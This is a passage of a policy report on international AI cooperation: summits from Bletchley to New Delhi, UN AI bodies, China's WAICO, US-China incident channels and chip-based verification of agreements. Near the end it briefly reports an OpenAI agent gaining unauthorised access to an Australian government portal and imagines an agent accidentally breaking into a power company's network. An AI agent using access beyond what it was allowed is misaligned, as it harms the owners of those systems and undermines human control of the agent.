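The main difficulty with sharing schemes is that they depend on the giver's consent. Amodei's proposal makes sharing conditional on political support, so a country that wants to stay on good terms with China may not qualify. A windfall clause relies on a company's directors to honour a promise once it has become very expensive, under a government that may want the money spent at home. Benefits also end if the giver changes its mind, unless the recipients have gained something lasting, such as trained engineers, their own machines or a copy of the model weights.

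Many governments seem to prefer help with building their own capacity. Before a United Nations meeting on AI in the summer of 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group that ranked building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Training engineers and paying for reliable electricity would give a rival very little military advantage, so the leading powers have less reason to refuse this help than to withhold their newest model. This help would probably also do more good for a country like Malawi than access to that model.

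## Why has international cooperation on AI stayed weak, and where does it still work?

Between 2023 and 2026, governments held four global AI summits, set up two United Nations bodies and founded an AI organisation in Shanghai. None of these can stop a company from training a model or force a state to share one. Countries with frontier models see little to gain from binding themselves to rules, and nobody has a trusted way to check whether a rival keeps its promises. Cooperation works better on narrow technical problems, where a country can learn from a rival without giving away much of its own knowledge.

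### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed | Main promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Study the risks of frontier AI together | A regular scientific report, and government testing institutes in several countries |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union, without China; separately, 16 companies (later 20) | Governments: propose thresholds for severe risk. Companies: publish safety policies | 12 company policies by March 2025, but no agreed thresholds |
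| Paris, February 2025 | 62 countries, including China and India, but not the United States or Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | A foundation for public-interest AI, starting with $400 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Spread access to AI through voluntary projects | Voluntary programmes for sharing tools and know-how |

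Britain kept the first summit small, with about 100 participants from 30 countries, most of them advanced in AI, according to GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg. They discussed only a few dangers, such as AI helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, which made it easier for the United States and China to sign the same text. The summit's most lasting product is the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio leads. The United States backed the first full edition in 2025 but not the second in 2026.

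At the Seoul summit, companies made a commitment that outsiders could check. They promised to publish, before the Paris summit, the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model if they could not make it safe. In March 2025 the research group METR counted 12 companies with such policies. The 12 did not include any of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

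More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, and the agenda grew to include jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. The New Delhi summit, the first in a developing country, went further in that direction. At the summit, AI companies promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. As the summits grew, more countries signed, but they made fewer verifiable commitments.

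Signing an international declaration on AI can commit a country to little. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and the United States then endorsed the summit's declaration. It could do both because the declaration is voluntary.

### Why Washington and London refused to sign in Paris

The Paris statement committed its signatories to very little and, according to GIGA, affirmed that states should keep sovereign control over their AI strategies. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain agreed to separate texts on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it was not rejecting the whole agenda. A few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its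 stated concern about national security.

The American government did not publish its objections to particular clauses. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised other countries against technology deals with authoritarian governments, at a time when China was about to sign the statement. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" were also associated with diversity and climate policies that the new administration was dismantling at home, though it did not give this as its reason.

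GIGA interprets the American and British refusals to sign the Paris text as a shift from leading the discussion on AI safety to protecting national interests. It calls them a severe blow because the two countries account for about 40% of the world's AI funding. That figure is much better evidence for the importance of the American refusal than of the British one, since Britain has no frontier laboratory of its own. Both governments signed in New Delhi a year later, so they seem to have objected more to the contents of the Paris text than to joint declarations in general.

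### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 without a vote. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from the same country. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits each year, but its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all 193 member states as well as companies and campaign groups.

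The consensus ended in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the panel's members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can still work despite US opposition, but it needs information about unreleased models, and American companies have most of that information.

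Neither body received much money. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to support them within existing resources, while the UN was cutting staff because members had not paid their dues.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its rules call for a summary by two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, instead of a negotiated agreement. The meeting could therefore let countries outside the leading powers state their views, but it could not bind the United States or China. A second meeting is due in New York in 2027.

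UN plans to help poorer countries build AI capacity depend on donations. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Based on World Bank projections, five American companies will together invest that much every day and a half in 2026. The fund could still train many engineers, but governments have no obligation to contribute, and the United States, the richest potential donor, voted against the UN's scientific panel.

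### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has built an alternative with a permanent headquarters. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The day after the signing, President Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

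The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body that aims to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". An organisation with such aims can run training courses, draft standards and coordinate aid, but its members would have to give it much more power before it could inspect a laboratory or punish a member.

Guterres attended the launch of WAICO and called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 governance initiative. His presence gave the organisation some standing at the UN. But he also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO started with 29 members, while the Global Dialogue is open to all 193 UN members.

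Critics worry that WAICO will serve its host, China, which could use it to promote Chinese suppliers and technical standards. The organisation's principle that every state decides what AI may say at home also suits governments that censor. GIGA had already described Chinese technology exports, including involvement in Zimbabwe's surveillance systems, as a means of gaining influence. The danger is real, but American export programmes also tie help to American suppliers. Whether WAICO is different will depend on whether it funds things that members can use with other countries' technology, such as electricity and training.

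Countries can join without giving up other partners. A September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Science and Technology Daily cites with approval, found that many middle powers are "joining everything". This is a sensible way to hedge when membership requires little of them, so a long membership list is weak evidence of support for Chinese leadership.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

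The Biden administration held one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026.

| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start talks between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
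| Shenzhen, 19 November | Support for human control; an American account of an understanding on military AI |
| Miami, mid-December | Due at the G20 summit |

After the May meeting, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collected specialists' views on the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. The first AI dialogue under Trump took place in September, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had reported it would. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the two sides kept chip controls out of the talks.

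Both governments announced the incident channel less than a week later, in nearly identical words except for the name of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text, which refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text, which refers to an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the new term. Chinese officials nevertheless continued to write "AI". The difference is harmless here, but a disagreement about what "superintelligence" covers would matter a great deal in a treaty.

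Berkowitz points out that the announcements do not specify which incidents are serious enough to report. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

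The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both versions. Under the narrower one, a commander could approve an operation and let AI choose every target in it.

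China's official account of the meeting does not mention the military understanding. In that account, relayed by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, along with energy and farm products. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the statement on nuclear weapons. The new understanding may exist, but so far the only source for it is one American official's description, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

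The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the presidents met. Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The talks have therefore not softened either side's restrictions, but they have continued despite new ones, which is some evidence that both governments value them.

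### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to pursue cooperation on AI through the G20, which includes the United States, China, the European Union and large developing countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

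Independent checks are the most ambitious item in the proposed G20 compact. Britain's own checks had just proved fragile when the White House briefly asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute that tests them. A compact could give such testing a firmer basis if it specified which models testers may see and how early. But the G20 works by consensus, so every member would have to accept the wording, including an American administration that rejects global rules. The most likely result is another voluntary text. That text could still be useful if countries agreed on a common form for reporting incidents, because companies could start using the form without a treaty.

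### Unequal stakes and suspicion of the rules

Hardly any country outside the United States and China has a frontier developer to restrain. A limit on the strongest models would burden American companies the most and would barely affect a country like Laos, which has little to offer in exchange. This imbalance helps explain why many countries sign general principles but few can influence what the leading companies do.

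Almost any specific limit on AI would favour either the United States or China. If they agreed that nobody would train a model more capable than the best one on sale today, Chinese companies, which are only months behind, could soon catch up, and the American lead would disappear. If they agreed instead to stop adding chips, the United States would keep its roughly sevenfold lead in computing power. American officials would see the first rule as a concession to China, and Chinese officials would see the second as making their disadvantage permanent. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a treaty that reduced the leader's advantage without reducing hostility could even make the leader less careful.

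Each side suspects the other of using AI safety concerns for its own advantage. In September, after prominent AI executives called for stricter regulation, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media treated warnings by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as fearmongering meant to help the United States. They had some grounds for this, because Amodei had called both for cooperating with China and for preventing it from becoming the dominant AI power. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the Washington summit, Chinese commentators were also saying that the Americans wanted talks only because China was gaining the upper hand.

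### Safety or development first

Developing countries often have a different complaint. An opinion article in The Star, a Kenyan newspaper, argues that wealthy countries and large companies set standards in exclusive forums and treat their own interests as universal. It calls for AI cooperation to support poverty reduction, health care and infrastructure, and describes American chip controls as a way of preserving dominance. Governments took a similar view in the UN's consultation before the Geneva meeting and made building their own capacity their first priority.

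AI safety and development are compatible aims. Poorer countries also suffer when criminals misuse AI, and a testing laboratory in Nairobi would improve both safety and skills. But diplomats have limited time and money, and the two aims require concessions from different parties. A few rich companies would have to accept limits under a safety agreement, while rich countries would have to pay for development. Governments unwilling to impose limits or provide money can still sign a broad statement supporting both aims.

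### Politics at home

Trump has promised voters American dominance in AI, so any limit on it looks like a retreat. Congress is pushing him towards tighter chip controls whatever he says to Xi. After Shenzhen, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who saw the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics of Washington as threats to the détente. Chinese negotiators have to consider whether the next Congress or president would keep an American promise.

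Xi faces no election, and AI diplomacy helps him present China as a responsible power. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports analysts' view that he gained more than Trump from the year's three meetings. His difficulty is secrecy, because reporting an incident honestly could mean admitting to a foreign government that a Chinese company, or the officials supervising it, had lost control of a system. American companies face lawsuits and falling share prices for similar admissions, but journalists or employees may reveal the incident anyway.

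### Checking a rival's promises

Arms control offers a precedent for agreements between governments that distrust each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Checking that nobody built more was harder, because a Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors therefore stayed outside the factory for up to 13 years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The Americans measured what left through the gate and X-rayed part of the largest containers, which let them tell the missiles apart without learning how the permitted one worked.

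AI inspectors at a data centre would have trouble telling how its chips are being used, since the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes that each chip record, at random moments, a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the weights, but it would change if they changed. The developer would also keep a log of its training runs. Inspectors would later check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips match the log, then repeat short stretches of the training to make sure the developer had not falsified it.

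Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by checking a fairly small sample of chips. If the run uses 1% of a data centre's chips, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). But the chips would need tamper-resistant recording, and inspectors would need to know where all the chips are, because the sample would miss a smuggled batch in an undeclared building. Newer training methods also make inspection harder, because models now spend much of their training producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

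The missile comparison fails in other ways. Deleting a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the model is gone, as destroying a missile does, because the developer can copy them first. Missiles had one purpose and belonged to two governments, but AI chips belong mostly to companies and also run software for hospitals and banks, so inspections would expose commercial secrets. A missile's range stays the same, but better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit would soon allow what it once prevented. The comparison holds up best for chips, since inspectors can count them.

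The missile treaty also shows how verified agreements can end. Its inspections stopped in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build such weapons. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same complaint as soon as a third country came close to the frontier.

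### Where rivals can still work together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, propose judging each kind of joint work by what could go wrong. The work might advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that methods for verifying agreements and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Applied to the work that governments are discussing, the test gives roughly these results:

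| Joint work | What a rival could learn | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for reporting incidents | Little, apart from the incidents themselves | Good |
| Tools for verifying agreements | How the tools work, and perhaps how to evade them | Good, if both sides can inspect the tools |
| General methods for testing models | How to measure abilities, which also helps developers improve them | Fair |
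| Test questions about weapons or hacking | Dangerous knowledge, and what the other government knows | Poor |
| Training methods that make models more obedient | Techniques that also make a better product or weapon | Poor to fair |

Rivals have an extra reason to develop verification tools together, because neither side would trust equipment that only the other had built. But a partner could hide a weakness in the software and later use it to spy on data centres, so both sides would need to read all the code and build the equipment from parts that each can test.

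Most practical cooperation on testing AI is among countries on good terms. In San Francisco in November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI safety institutes. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Members have tested the same models in different languages and compared ways of testing AI agents. This work is useful because small differences in wording or settings can change a model's score, so two governments may disagree about how dangerous a model is only because they tested it differently.

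The network survived the American turn against global governance partly by narrowing its purpose. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without the words "safety" or "governance". Shared measurements do not commit governments to any policy, and American companies benefit if one set of tests satisfies several countries.

China is not a member, but it launched its own counterpart just before the Paris summit, which GIGA took as a sign of readiness to cooperate. Researchers have been able to meet more easily than governments. In 2025, scientists from American and Chinese institutions helped write the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. It argues that even competitors have reasons to share some of this work. Rival aircraft makers similarly share information about accidents, since a crash caused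 by one company's error can frighten passengers away from all of them.

Incident reporting follows the same logic. If an AI agent in Shanghai accidentally breaks into an American power company's network, Beijing has a strong interest in telling Washington quickly that it was not an attack. The message would reveal an embarrassing failure but very little about how to build the agent. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. An ambiguous AI incident could turn into a military crisis.

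A communication channel between governments helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for technical staff to discuss AI might work better than one that needs a minister's permission, particularly if both sides rehearse with invented incidents and agree in advance on what to report. Neither government has announced such exercises.

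Other countries have weaker arrangements. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, introduced a common reporting framework in Paris through which AI companies can describe how they manage risks. The reports are voluntary and yearly, so countries can't rely on them for a warning on the day something goes wrong. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. The channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia, which depended on its own monitoring or on the company to find out.
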